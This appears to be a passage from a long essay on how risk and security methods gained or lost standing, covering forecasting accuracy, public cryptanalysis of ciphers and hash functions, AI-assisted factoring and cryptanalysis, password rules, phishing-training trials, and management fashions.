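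The Forecasting Research Institute hoped that accuracy on short-range questions would show whose long-range forecasts to trust. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved. Superforecasters and experts had both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance, and experts 8.6 per cent, to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did in July of that year. Across four such measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given what happened an average probability of 9.7 per cent and experts 24.6 per cent.

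The four AI results don't establish that the experts are also right about extinction, because the results are closely related and so are more like one surprise than four. Still, a superforecaster whose low estimate of extinction risk depended on slow AI progress should revise it. Experts did worse than superforecasters on some climate technologies. They expected machines to be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

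Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts helped a lot, but even the median did not clearly beat the rule that trends would continue. Many of the questions favored such rules, though, because they concerned slow-moving trends or unlikely events that didn't happen. The old checks on Delphi forecasts did not include comparisons with simple rules.

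The institute found almost no correlation between a person's accuracy on the short questions and their estimates of long-term risk. The next batch of questions resolves in 2030, and the extinction forecasts resolve in 2100. In 2030, researchers can check whether people who forecast well over three years also do so over eight.

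## Cybersecurity: ciphers tested by public attack

A cipher scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. Cryptographers can publish a new cipher and invite people to break it straight away, whereas forecasters have to wait for events to test their predictions. An attacker who works out the key can read the messages, whatever experts think of the cipher. This gives cryptography, the most mathematical part of cybersecurity, a better outside test than most methods in risk analysis, bioethics or futures studies have had.

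A successful attack shows that a cipher is weak, but years of failed attacks show only that the people who tried did not find a way in.

### Why designers publish their ciphers

Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a military cipher should stay safe even if the enemy knows how it works, and most cryptographers now agree. Every device that uses a cipher contains its design, and sooner or later somebody will take one apart. If the cipher's safety depends on a secret design, users may then have to replace every device, whereas they can change a stolen key in seconds.

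Publishing also exposes mistakes. Anyone can invent a cipher that they can't break themselves, so designers need strangers to attack their ciphers, and cryptographers build careers on breaking each other's work. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) describes the principle that systems earn trust by "surviving repeated attempts to break them".

Cryptographers measure a cipher's strength in bits. A cipher with 128-bit security should take about 2¹²⁸ steps to break, and each bit an attack removes halves the work. Many ciphers repeat one scrambling step, called a round, and researchers test attacks on versions with fewer rounds. If the best attack on a ten-round cipher breaks seven rounds, the other three are its safety margin.

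### The open contests

IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES) with advice from the National Security Agency (NSA), and the US government adopted it in 1977. IBM and the NSA did not explain the reasons for parts of the design, which made people suspicious. The 56-bit key was also too short. In 1998 a campaign group built a machine that found a DES key in 56 hours.

By then the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had opened a public contest for a replacement, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). It later ran contests for a hash function, SHA-3, and for post-quantum schemes, which should resist attack by future quantum computers.

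| Contest | Accepted entries | Left after each cut | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES, 1998–2000 | 15 | 5 | 1 |
| SHA-3, 2008–2012 | 51 | 14, then 5 | 1 |
| Post-quantum, 2017–2022 | 69 | 26, then 15 | 4 |

NIST also kept four more post-quantum schemes for further study in 2022, and chose one of them in 2025.

Some AES candidates dropped out because of attacks, and others because they were slow. Cryptographers found a weakness in Magenta, Deutsche Telekom's entry, at the conference where its designers presented it. NIST thought all five finalists were secure enough, and chose Rijndael, a Belgian design, largely because it was fast on many kinds of hardware. Another finalist, Serpent, was slower but had a larger safety margin, so a more cautious judge might have chosen it.

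The winners depended on earlier results. In the early 1990s researchers published two general methods for attacking DES. Both exploit statistical patterns linking a cipher's input to its output. Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen arranged Rijndael's rounds so that they could show such patterns fading after a few rounds. Daemen later helped design Keccak, which won the SHA-3 contest.

### Withdrawing MD5 and SHA-1

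A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. When people sign a contract digitally, they sign its fingerprint, so nobody should be able to make two files with the same fingerprint, which cryptographers call a collision. Otherwise, a fraudster could make a harmless contract and a fraudulent one for which the same signature is valid.

MD5, published in 1992, became one of the most widely used hash functions. Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues published collisions for it in 2004, but some companies that issue security certificates for websites kept using it. In 2008 another team used a collision to forge a certificate that would have let them impersonate almost any secure site, and the issuer they exploited quickly dropped MD5. In 2012 investigators found that the spyware Flame had used an MD5 collision to pass itself off as Microsoft software.

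The authorities moved sooner on SHA-1, a stronger function from 1995. Finding a collision should have taken about 2⁸⁰ steps. In 2005 Wang and two colleagues described a way to do it in 2⁶⁹ steps, about 2,000 times fewer but still too many for anyone to carry out. The next year NIST nevertheless told federal agencies to stop using SHA-1 for signatures by the end of 2010. Researchers at Google and a Dutch institute produced the first actual collision in 2017, and the main browsers stopped accepting SHA-1 certificates that year.

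SHA-1 was dropped because of evidence, as a failed method should be, although it took far too long. NIST started the SHA-3 contest partly because it feared that SHA-2, which resembles SHA-1, would be broken next. SHA-2 has held up, so SHA-3 has mostly been a backup.

### Rainbow and SIKE

The post-quantum contest had two embarrassing failures in 2022. One was Rainbow, a signature scheme known since 2005 and one of the seven finalists. In February, Ward Beullens showed how to recover a key for its smallest version in a weekend on a laptop.

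SIKE, a scheme for agreeing on secret keys, used a design from 2011. On 5 July 2022, NIST kept it for further study. Later that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru posted an attack that broke its smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core. They used a theorem that a pure mathematician had published in 1997.

Experts had been too confident. Of the 15 schemes left after two and a half years of public attack, at least these two were broken within about two more years. A scheme's survival for a decade is therefore weaker evidence of its security than it sounds, especially if few people understand the mathematics well enough to attack the scheme.

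But the contest also worked, because neither scheme became a standard. NIST had deliberately kept candidates that relied on different mathematics, so it had others to choose from. The outcome was partly luck, because NIST might have selected Rainbow if it had chosen in 2021.

### What a security proof claims

Designers supplement the evidence from failed attacks with proofs of the form "if problem X is hard, this scheme is safe against attackers of type Y". The usual proof is a reduction, which shows how to turn any method of breaking the scheme into a method of solving X.

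Michael Rabin's 1979 encryption scheme has one of the simplest security proofs. The owner multiplies two secret prime numbers and publishes the result, N. To encrypt a message, which is itself a number, the sender squares it, divides by N and keeps the remainder. Anyone who can reliably undo this can also find the secret primes. Here is how, using N = 77, which is far too small for real use.

1. Pick a random number, say 9. Its square is 81, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 77.
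2. Give the 4 to the codebreaker and ask for a number whose square leaves that remainder. There are four possible answers: 2, 9, 68 and 75. The codebreaker can't tell which one you started with.
3. If the answer is 2, subtract it from 9. The result, 7, is one of the secret primes. If the answer is 75, the difference is 66, which shares the factor 11 with 77.
4. If the answer is 9 or 68, you learn nothing, so start again with another number.

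Each attempt has an even chance of success, so the codebreaker would soon give you the primes. If factoring large numbers is hard, no such codebreaker can exist.

The type of attacker matters just as much. The proof is correct, but it only covers attackers who can't get numbers of their choice decrypted. If a server holds the key and will decrypt any number a stranger sends it, an attacker can use the server as the codebreaker and follow the same four steps to steal the primes.

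### The argument over proofs

Neal Koblitz, one of the inventors of elliptic-curve cryptography, and Alfred Menezes have spent years criticising how their colleagues use such proofs. In *Another look at "provable security"* (2007), they argued that the theorem-and-proof style often misleads people about security. The journal printed the article with an *Editor's Note* (2007) admitting that some in the field thought it unsuitable for publication there.

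*Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (2019) lists ten important proofs that turned out to contain errors. Seven had appeared at the field's two leading conferences. Judging by the survey's dates, the errors typically went unnoticed for seven or eight years. OCB2, a scheme for encrypting and authenticating messages, was published with a security proof in 2004 and became an international standard in 2009. Researchers found practical attacks on it in 2018.

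A proof can also describe a slightly different system from the one people use. When two Bluetooth devices pair, each sends the other a point on a curve, with coordinates x and y. Both devices then show a six-digit number, and the owner checks that the numbers match. In 2009 a cryptographer published what he called a "rigorous proof of security" for this procedure. He had assumed the digits depended on both coordinates, but in real devices they depended only on x. Nine years later, Biham and Neumann showed that an attacker between the devices could set both y values to zero without changing the digits. A quarter of the time, both devices would then agree on a key of zero, which the attacker would know.

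A correct proof may guarantee very little security. Suppose that solving problem X takes 2¹²⁸ steps, but the proof shows only that breaking the scheme takes at least 2⁻⁴⁰ times as many. The guarantee is then 2⁸⁸ steps, and cryptographers often ignore such gaps when they choose key sizes. MQDSS, a candidate in the post-quantum contest, had a proof that gave no figures for particular key sizes. Its designers aimed for 128-bit security, but in 2019 two researchers found a way to forge signatures in 2⁹⁵ operations without contradicting the proof.

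The replies were angry but made a serious argument. Goldreich's *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (2006) pointed out that attackers choose their methods after the designer has finished, and usually choose something the designer did not expect, so intuition about what an attacker will do is especially untrustworthy. He also argued that a simple assumption, such as that a calculation is hard to reverse, is much easier to judge than the security of a whole system. *The Swift-Boating of Modern Cryptography*, a 2007 blog post, added that engineers can test an algorithm for planning deliveries by using it, but can't test a cipher against attacks nobody has thought of. On this view, mistakes in proofs are a reason to check proofs more carefully.

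Another theorist, Richard Lipton, was more sympathetic. In *Breaking Provably Secure Systems* (2010), he granted that Koblitz had made "some serious points" and told a story about a man whose formula was supposed to show that his operating system had no leaks. Lipton proved that the formula was true of every function, so it could not show whether the system leaked.

The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. Koblitz and Menezes accept that proofs make designers more precise and rule out whole classes of attack, so that testers can concentrate on the rest. They mainly want people to call the proofs "arguments". Goldreich's case for proofs is convincing, but it doesn't establish that the published proofs are right or that they describe real devices. As Herley and van Oorschot argue about security research more broadly in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific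 Pursuit*, only observation can show how well a mathematical model fits the world.

Recent evidence mostly favours the critics. For *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis* (2026), Naskrecki used AI agents to search published schemes for flaws, and reports that eight did not meet their stated claims. Each failure was "one level above its supporting assumption", meaning that the underlying problem was still hard but the scheme did not use it properly.

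### Factoring records and key lengths

RSA, which has protected much of the internet's traffic, depends on the difficulty of factoring. Researchers have measured that difficulty for decades by factoring published challenge numbers. Anyone can check a claimed record by multiplying the two primes.

According to *Integer factorization records*, the record for factoring general numbers was 663 bits in 2005, 768 in 2009, 795 in 2019 and 829 in February 2020. It was not broken again until September 2026, when it was broken twice in 16 days. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that Eric Lu reached 862 bits with the coding agent Devin, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic reached 896 with Claude. The agents adapted existing software to run on graphics processors (GPUs). Factoring the larger number took ten days and about 30 GPU-years of computing, according to *Can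 AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026).

These records are less dramatic than they look. From 2005 to 2020 the record rose by about 11 bits a year. At that pace it would have reached roughly 900 bits by September 2026, so the agents only brought it back to the old trend. The bigger change is in who can set a record. The 2009 record needed a large team from several institutes, whereas Weis worked with an AI system and idle machines.

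Official advice had stayed well ahead of the factoring record. NIST told agencies to stop using 1,024-bit keys for most purposes by the end of 2013. When the record reached 829 bits in 2020, standard practice was already to use at least 2,048 bits, according to SciTechDaily. A 1,024-bit number is about 30 times as hard to factor as Weis's, by the usual formula for the best published method. That would take about 900 GPU-years, or about a month on 10,000 GPUs, which fits Weis's warning that many organisations could now break such keys. *Is RSA broken?* (2026) estimates that a 2,048-bit number is 35 billion times as hard to factor as the record.

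The people who set key lengths chose well, as long as nobody finds a better method of factoring. Factoring records measure progress with known methods, so they can't be used to predict a new one.

### AI systems as attackers

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced two attacks found with its model Claude Mythos Preview, including one on HAWK, a signature scheme in another NIST contest. According to Birch's *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (2026), HAWK had survived two years of expert review before the model, working largely alone for about 60 hours, found a hidden symmetry in it. The attack cut the work of recovering a key for the smallest test version from about 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸. HAWK's designers confirmed the result and withdrew the scheme.

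The other attack was on seven of the ten rounds of AES. It was 200 to 800 times faster than the previous attack of its kind, but still impractical. Researchers first reached seven rounds around 2000, so the three-round safety margin has not shrunk in about 25 years. Aumasson (2026), in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, suggests that the more significant result may be that the model found nothing stronger.

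In November, Anthropic also reported a quantum algorithm for problems on module lattices, the mathematical structures behind two of the new post-quantum standards. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers who review such discoveries, explains that the algorithm is much worse than the attacks already known, because it needs far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations at the sizes the standards use. It would matter if the standards used much larger structures. CIRG expects improvements, and advises organisations to keep moving to the new standards but to make each scheme easy to replace.

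The most serious news came in December. On the 2nd, the NSA urged operators of national security systems to move to post-quantum schemes faster, citing discoveries by AI companies that affect cryptography now in use. It also warned that adversaries are already storing encrypted messages to read later. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the public faced no immediate threat and the post-quantum standards were unaffected. They did not name the vulnerable schemes, but Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and had been briefed, told people to assume that the warning covers anything using RSA or elliptic curves (quoted in Tsai 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*).

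If Prince's advice is a good guide, decades of public attack missed a serious flaw in some of the world's most closely studied schemes. The estimate of 35 billion for 2,048-bit keys would also be too high, perhaps by a lot.

The companies are keeping their methods secret, which is sensible while so many systems remain exposed, but other cryptographers can't yet check the findings or work out how far they extend. Five days before the companies' statement, CIRG asked AI laboratories to share which systems they had attacked without success and how hard they had tried. Failed attacks are the main evidence that a cipher is secure, but researchers seldom publish them.

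## Cybersecurity: password rules and phishing training

A good cipher doesn't protect an email account if somebody guesses the password or the owner types it into a fake login page. Employers have tried to prevent guessing by requiring complicated passwords and regular changes. They have also trained staff to recognise phishing emails, which trick people into opening a dangerous link or giving away a password.

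Password rules and phishing training became standard before anyone had tested them well. Cryptographers can test a cipher by attacking it as soon as its designer publishes it. The value of a password rule, however, depends on how millions of people respond to it, and for years researchers had little data on that.

### How NIST scored passwords

The password rules spread largely because of an eight-page appendix to *Electronic Authentication Guideline* (Burr, Dodson and Polk, 2004), which explained how US federal agencies should check people's identities online. In the appendix, Bill Burr, a manager at the standards body NIST, estimated how hard passwords are to guess.

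The appendix measured strength in bits, as cryptographers do for ciphers. A password with 20 bits should be as hard to guess as a random choice among 2²⁰ equally likely options. Eight characters picked at random from a standard keyboard have about 52 bits. People don't pick at random, so NIST used a rougher rule, based partly on how predictable English text is:

1. Count 4 bits for the first character, 2 for each of the next seven, 1.5 for each from the ninth to the twentieth, and 1 for each after that.
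2. Add 6 bits if users must include both capitals and characters that aren't letters.
3. Add up to 6 bits if the system rejects passwords that appear in a large dictionary.

By this rule an eight-character password has 4 + 14 = 18 bits, or 24 if the user has to include a capital and a symbol. NIST then calculated how many guesses a system could allow while keeping an attacker's chance of getting in to at most 1 in 1,024, the limit for the lower of two security levels. With 18 bits the system could allow 256 guesses, and with 24 bits it could allow 16,384, so by NIST's estimate the capital and symbol made the password 64 times as strong.

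NIST acknowledged that these figures had little support. The *Electronic Authentication Guideline* says that "we do not have much data on the passwords users choose" and that system administrators were reluctant to share the data they had. It also warns that people would often put the required characters at the beginning or end, so the benefit was probably modest. The Week's *The man responsible for most of your password headaches was wrong* reports that Burr looked for data, found none, and was under time pressure. Gizmodo reports that he relied mostly on a white paper from the 1980s.

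Companies, government agencies and schools across North America adopted the advice despite these cautions, as CTV News' *The man behind those annoying password rules now says he was wrong* describes. The advice included changing passwords every 90 days, according to Reilly (2017) in *Why Your ‘Strong’ Password Isn’t That Strong*. Weir, Aggarwal and colleagues (2010), in *Testing Metrics for Password Creation Policies*, thought it unlikely that any other document had influenced password policies as much as the one containing this advice.

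### What people did with the rules

The missing data became available when an attacker stole 32 million passwords from RockYou, a company that made applications for social networks, and posted them online. Weir and colleagues ran standard cracking methods against samples of these passwords to test whether NIST's scores predicted how well passwords resist guessing.

NIST's password scores did not match the results of real attacks. The formula treats a password as a random pick from equally likely options, so an attacker who makes twice as many guesses should crack twice as many passwords. In practice, many people choose the same few passwords, and attackers try those first. For example, the formula gives "Password1!" 27 bits, which implies that a single guess has a 1 in 134 million chance of being right. If one user in 1,000 picks that password, an attacker who tries it has a 1 in 1,000 chance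 of cracking a randomly chosen user's password.

The rules also made people's choices more predictable than NIST assumed when it set its bonus. Weir and colleagues note that users who must include three digits often just add "123" to a weak password. The researchers acknowledge that people may choose better passwords at work than for a social network, so the RockYou data can't show exactly how weak office passwords are.

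Regular password changes are supposed to lock out anyone who has stolen a password. In 2010 Zhang, Monrose and Reiter tested this on more than 7,700 old accounts at the University of North Carolina, whose owners had to pick a new password every three months. For 17 per cent of the accounts, an attacker who knew an earlier password could guess the next one within about five tries. Many people had changed only a digit or capitalised a different letter.

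### The reversal

British government guidance dropped the old approach in 2015, and NIST largely followed it in June 2017, according to Bentham's Gaze, a blog by security researchers at University College London. Two months later Burr told the *Wall Street Journal*, "Much of what I did I now regret." By then he had helped to correct it by working with Grassi, Fenton and colleagues on the 2017 rewrite, *Digital Identity Guidelines*.

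The 2017 version of *Digital Identity Guidelines* advised against requiring special characters or regular password changes. The 2025 edition (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues) forbids both, though systems must still force a change if there is evidence that somebody has stolen the password. A password must have at least 15 characters if it is the only protection for an account, or eight if the user also needs something else to log in, such as a code from a phone. Systems must reject common or previously stolen passwords, limit wrong guesses, and let people use password managers, which are programs that create and remember passwords.

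NIST's *Strength of Passwords* gives the agency's reasons. Stolen password databases had shown that the old rules helped less than people first thought, and the rules made passwords much harder to use and remember. Someone who would have chosen "password" is likely to choose "Password1!" under these rules, and attackers know this.

The new advice has better evidence behind it. In experiments with password-guessing software, a rule that required only length worked very well compared with other rules. But NIST points out that a long password is no better than a short one if its owner gives it to a criminal.

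NIST's guidelines bind only federal agencies, and many organisations have been slow to follow them. When Kevin Lee and two colleagues at Princeton checked 120 popular websites in 2022, 45 per cent still required passwords to contain particular kinds of characters, and 75 per cent let users choose some of the most common passwords. These figures don't cover employers' rules for staff passwords, or any changes since the 2025 edition of the guidelines.

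This was still a real correction. NIST withdrew its support for a standard method because of a negative result, although it took seven years after the RockYou study to do so.

### Phishing training before the large trials

Phishing clearly matters, but estimates of how much vary greatly. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) repeats a US government agency's figure that more than 90 per cent of successful cyberattacks begin with phishing. A 2023 IBM study put it at 16 per cent of breaches, which still made it the largest single source. The two figures count different things, but they could lead an employer to very different decisions about how much to spend on training.

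In the usual form of training, called embedded training, an employer sends its staff fake phishing emails. Anyone who clicks the link sees a page explaining the mistake and how to avoid it. The idea is that people learn best just after making an error.

In early studies, laboratory volunteers got better at spotting phishing, and staff in some organisations clicked on fake phishing emails less often as training went on. But the volunteers had agreed to spend time on the material, sometimes 15 minutes, and several of the workplace studies had no untrained group for comparison. If a company's first fake email is more convincing than its last, clicks will fall even if nobody has learned anything.

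### The first large trial

Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, avoided this problem. The researchers, from ETH Zurich, worked with a company that had more than 56,000 employees in logistics, finance, transport and IT. The company picked 14,733 employees at random and sent each one eight fake phishing emails over 15 months. Half saw a training page whenever they did something dangerous, such as entering a password, and half did not. A specialist firm had designed the page according to recommended practice, but employees didn't have to read it.

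The group with training did worse. Its members clicked 3,593 times, compared with 3,087 in the other group, and took 27 per cent more dangerous actions. Some employees may have misunderstood the page. Of those who remembered it in a later questionnaire, 43 per cent said it had made them feel safe. This explanation is tentative because only 151 people completed the questionnaire.

The same trial found that a simpler measure, putting a warning above the fake emails, reduced clicks by about two-thirds. The company randomly assigned employees to see no warning, a short warning or a detailed one. Those without warnings clicked 3,964 times, while the groups with short and detailed warnings clicked 1,427 and 1,289 times. The real benefit may be smaller. The company put these warnings only on its own fake emails, so employees may have learned that a warning meant a test. In normal use, warnings would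 also appear on some harmless messages, and people might ignore them.

### The trial at UC San Diego Health

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 19,789 employees of a large American health system. Each employee received one fake phishing email a month for eight months in 2023. The health system randomly divided the staff into five groups. When people in the control group clicked, they saw only an error message. Each of the other four groups got a different kind of training page, either plain text or an interactive quiz, and either general or about the email that had just fooled them.

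Training helped only slightly. On average across the ten emails in the trial, about 14 per cent of the control group and 12 per cent of the trained groups clicked, a difference of 1.7 percentage points. If an attacker sends one such email to 20 people who each decide independently, the chance that at least one clicks is about 95 per cent without training and 92 per cent with it.

The choice of email mattered far more. Only 1.8 per cent of recipients fell for a notice about an Outlook password, while 30.8 per cent fell for one about a change in holiday policy. A manager who sent the holiday email in January and the password email in June could report a large improvement even if employees had learned nothing.

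The training had a weak effect partly because few people read it. More than half of visits to the training pages ended within 10 seconds, and people completed the training in only 24 per cent of visits. Employees also saw a page only if they clicked a phishing link, so in a typical month about nine in ten got no training. Over the eight months, 56 per cent of employees clicked at least once.

The health system also required everyone to take an annual security course. Ho and colleagues found no significant link between how recently people had taken it and how often they clicked on phishing links. This is weaker evidence than the main trial, because no group went without the course. But earlier studies had found that the benefits of such training fade within months, so people who had just taken the course should have done better if it worked.

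### What defenders of training can say

One objection is that both trials tested training that people could close or ignore. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* raises this objection to the first trial and argues for studying compulsory training. However, Lain and four colleagues had already run a follow-up, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024). According to Ho and colleagues, it found that training worked no better when it was compulsory or when staff were rewarded. Training reduced clicks a little, but so did emails that only warned staff of the consequences of failing future tests. Perhaps people mainly benefit from a reminder that phishing exists, which an employer can provide without a course.

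Better training might do more. At UC San Diego Health, people who had completed an interactive quiz had 19 per cent lower odds of clicking later than people who had received one but not finished it. Ho and colleagues think the quiz may have taught them something, because finishing a plain page brought no such benefit. But people finished the plain pages more often, so those who completed a quiz may have been an unusually careful minority. To find out whether the quiz itself helped, researchers would have to get a random half of the staff to finish it.

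Some non-randomised evidence also favours training. A study of 7,089 Korean organisations found fewer security incidents where staff spent more time on training. Organisations that invest in training probably invest in other defences too, so it is hard to know what the training contributed.

The most promising defence of phishing training is that it should be judged by how often employees report suspicious emails, rather than how often they click. In the first trial, employees could report emails by pressing a button, and about a tenth of the reports on the fake emails arrived within five minutes. During the trial's last five months, employees' reports helped to identify 252 real phishing campaigns. One quick report can protect everyone else, so training that made people report more could be worthwhile even if they clicked just as often. The next trial should measure reporting, which Ho and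 colleagues did not do.

For now, they suggest that employers would probably get more from technical defences. A password manager, for instance, can fill in a password only on the website it belongs to, so it won't enter the password on a fake page with a different address.

### Can evidence remove a security measure?

Employers often keep phishing training to satisfy regulators or insurers, and it is hard to prove that they could safely stop. In 2016 Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued that it is generally hard to disprove a claim that a security measure is necessary.

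No observation can refute the claim that a company must change its passwords every 90 days to be secure. Refuting it would require finding a company that is secure without the rule, and no observation can establish that a company is secure. If a company without the rule suffers a break-in, the rule's supporters will count that as evidence for it. If the company goes ten years without one, they can say that it was lucky or hasn't noticed the intruder. By contrast, a single break-in at a company that follows the rule refutes the claim that regular changes are enough. Herley concluded that new evidence can add measures to the list of necessary ones but can't remove any.

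He is right about claims in this form. Yet NIST did remove regular password changes from its list, because researchers had asked how often someone who knows an old password can work out the new one, and the answer could have supported the rule or counted against it. The claim that staff who get this training click less often than staff who don't could also be shown false, whereas a regulator who says only that training is essential has not made a testable claim.

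Herley and van Oorschot made a broader complaint in 2017 about the "science of security" that several governments had been funding. They could find no obvious way in which research under that label was more scientific than other security research. They relied on the philosopher Karl Popper's view that a scientific theory must risk being contradicted by observation. Researchers who say beforehand what would count against a claim also have to make the claim precise. Herley and van Oorschot want mathematical models checked against observation too, and NIST's password formula is a good example of why. It drew on respectable research into English text but failed when researchers tried it on real passwords.

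Spring and colleagues think such critics rely on an outdated picture of science, and they object to Popper's test in particular. In their view, Kuhn showed that scientists work from model examples rather than from logical statements that an observation can refute. They also argue that making reliable observations matters more than whether a claim is falsifiable, and that Popper gave no advice on how to do it. They would rather ask why scientific work in security produces unsatisfactory results.

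The phishing studies support them on this point. The early workplace studies made claims that could have been proved wrong, since clicks might have risen. But the studies lacked a control group, a weakness that Popper's test would not have exposed. The password rules fit Herley and van Oorschot's complaint better, because organisations enforced them for years without saying what evidence would change their minds. The two sides also disagree less than they seem to, since Herley and van Oorschot accept that falsifiability alone does not settle what counts as science, and that people can disagree about whether an observation has refuted a theory.

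Spring and colleagues also reject the common complaint that nobody can reproduce security research, because researchers can check a result in several ways, including by varying the study. In phishing research, for example, Ho and colleagues published their analysis code but could not share the data, and a contract with the training company barred them from publishing examples of the emails and training pages. Other researchers therefore can't repeat the study exactly, but they can run new trials with different staff and emails. An earlier randomised trial, with three rounds of fake emails, found no significant effect. Across that trial, the two large trials and the 2024 follow-up, results range from slight harm to a small benefit.

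## How methods became standard, and which signs separated progress from fashion

Employers still buy phishing training, although four randomised trials have found that it does little or no good, whereas cryptographers abandoned SIKE after one successful attack. The table gives answers to the five questions for all eight cases, as a first step towards explaining such differences.

| Case | Outside test | Agreement between teams | Later work depends on it | Dropped because of evidence | How it became standard |
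|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident rates | Partial: accident record, simulator crews | Poor on rates, better on ranking | Yes | Little so far | Regulators, after an accident |
| Fear of hazards | None for the advice drawn from it | Good on averages | Some | Starr's formulas | Never compulsory |
| Research review | None on harm to participants | Poor on procedure | Regulations do, research hardly | Almost nothing | Law, after a scandal; a textbook |
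| Advance directives | Large trials | Good | Some | The form as a complete solution, but only among researchers | Law |
| Delphi and scenarios | Some for Delphi, very little for scenarios | Rough | Little | Almost nothing | Research institutes and consultants |
| Forecasting tournaments | Many, on short questions | Good, under a common scoring rule | Yes | The four losing teams' methods | Not standard |
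| Ciphers | Constant public attack | Good, since anyone can check an attack | Yes | MD5, SHA-1, Rainbow, SIKE | Open contests |
| Passwords and phishing | Good tests only after adoption | Fair | Yes, for the new password advice | Complexity rules, but not phishing training | One official document; regulators and insurers |

People dropped the most methods in the two cases with the quickest outside tests, ciphers and forecasting tournaments. This is partly true by definition, since people can't drop a method because of evidence they don't have. Research ethics boards have dropped almost no methods because of evidence. That doesn't mean the boards fail to protect people, but if they did, nobody would know.

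Advance directives and phishing training are exceptions to the pattern. Both did badly in large trials and many researchers changed their minds about them, but hospitals and employers mostly kept using them. Outside tests seem to affect researchers' beliefs more than institutions' behaviour, which may depend on how the method became standard.

### Six routes to becoming standard

- Regulators demanded the method after an accident. Probabilistic risk assessment got its second chance from Three Mile Island.
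- Legislators required it, as Congress did with review boards in 1974 and with information about advance directives in 1990.
- A textbook filled an empty curriculum, which is how medical students came to learn the four principles.
- Consultants sold it to clients, as with scenario planning.
- One official document recommended it. The password rules spread this way.
- It won an open contest, like the cipher AES.

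Only the open contest requires anyone to test a method before it becomes standard, and contest winners have the best record. But ciphers are unusually easy to test, so the fairest comparison is between the ciphers and hash functions chosen by contest and those that weren't. IBM and the NSA designed DES in secret, and its key was too short. SHA-1 was also designed in secret and was later broken. However, SHA-2 came from the NSA without a contest too, and it has held up so far. DES and SHA-1 are also older than the contest winners, so they have had longer to fail. The comparison is therefore modest evidence in favour of contests.

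Adopting a method after an accident worked better than one might expect, because the Reactor Safety Study had drawn attention to small leaks and operator error before Three Mile Island. The NRC also came to use the study's method fairly modestly, by its own account combining calculated probabilities with engineers' judgement. Congress had much less evidence in 1990, and NIST admitted in 2004 that it had little data on real passwords. How a method becomes standard seems to matter mainly because it determines whether the method is tested before or after adoption.

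How hard it is to withdraw a method depends partly on who controls it. NIST could reverse its password advice by publishing a new document, and did so seven years after the RockYou study. It told agencies to stop using SHA-1 for signatures only a year after the first serious attack. But many other organisations that had adopted the same standards were slower to change. Browsers kept accepting SHA-1 certificates for years, and many popular websites kept the old password rules after NIST dropped them.

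A law is harder to withdraw because a majority of legislators must vote to repeal it. Nine years after the SUPPORT trial, Fagerlin and Schneider were still asking Congress to repeal the 1990 Act. Nobody controls the four principles, so nobody could withdraw them even if a trial's results counted against them.

A failed method is easier to abandon when a replacement exists. SHA-2 was already available when SHA-1 failed, but a hospital that stops handing out living wills has no equally cheap alternative to offer. Blame also matters, because a manager who keeps a useless security measure is unlikely to be blamed for a break-in, while one who removes it might be.

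Methods that consultants sell should be the easiest to drop, because each client can stop paying. Clients do drop them, sometimes in large numbers, but not always because of evidence.

### What drives intellectual fashions

Quality circles, in which workers meet to discuss how to improve their product, are a good example of a fashion. Abrahamson (1996), in *Management Fashion*, traced their popularity using surveys of firms and counts of articles in a business database. By one estimate he cites, 90 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies, adopted them between 1980 and 1982. By 1987, more than 80 per cent of the adopters had dropped them. The conference proceedings of the International Association of Quality Circles also grew thicker and then thinner.

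Abrahamson argues that such waves arise because investors and employees expect managers to use efficient techniques and keep up with progress. It is often unclear which techniques are efficient, so managers adopt the ones that look advanced, and consultants, gurus, magazines and business schools compete to supply them. People also expect progress to bring something new, so no technique can look advanced for long, even if it works.

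He doesn't think managers are simply gullible, since they also have real problems to solve and can learn something from following a fashion. A technique can also rise and fall for reasons other than fashion, such as a regulator requiring it and later withdrawing the requirement. His figures can't separate these explanations, because they show that companies dropped quality circles but not whether the circles had failed.

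Spell (1999) followed five techniques in *Where do management fashions come from, and how long do they stay?* and found support for the idea that management fashions appear in the popular press before the academic literature. This resembles Muehlhauser's point about cryonics and nanotechnology, whose advocates went to the public before they had done much technical work.

In another article also titled *Management Fashion*, Abrahamson and Fairchild found that people write emotionally about a technique as it becomes popular and more carefully as it declines. A thoughtful article about why a method failed is therefore weak evidence that the method declined because it failed. *Employee-management techniques* argues, more hopefully, that repeated waves of fashion can add up to large and lasting changes in what managers read and think.

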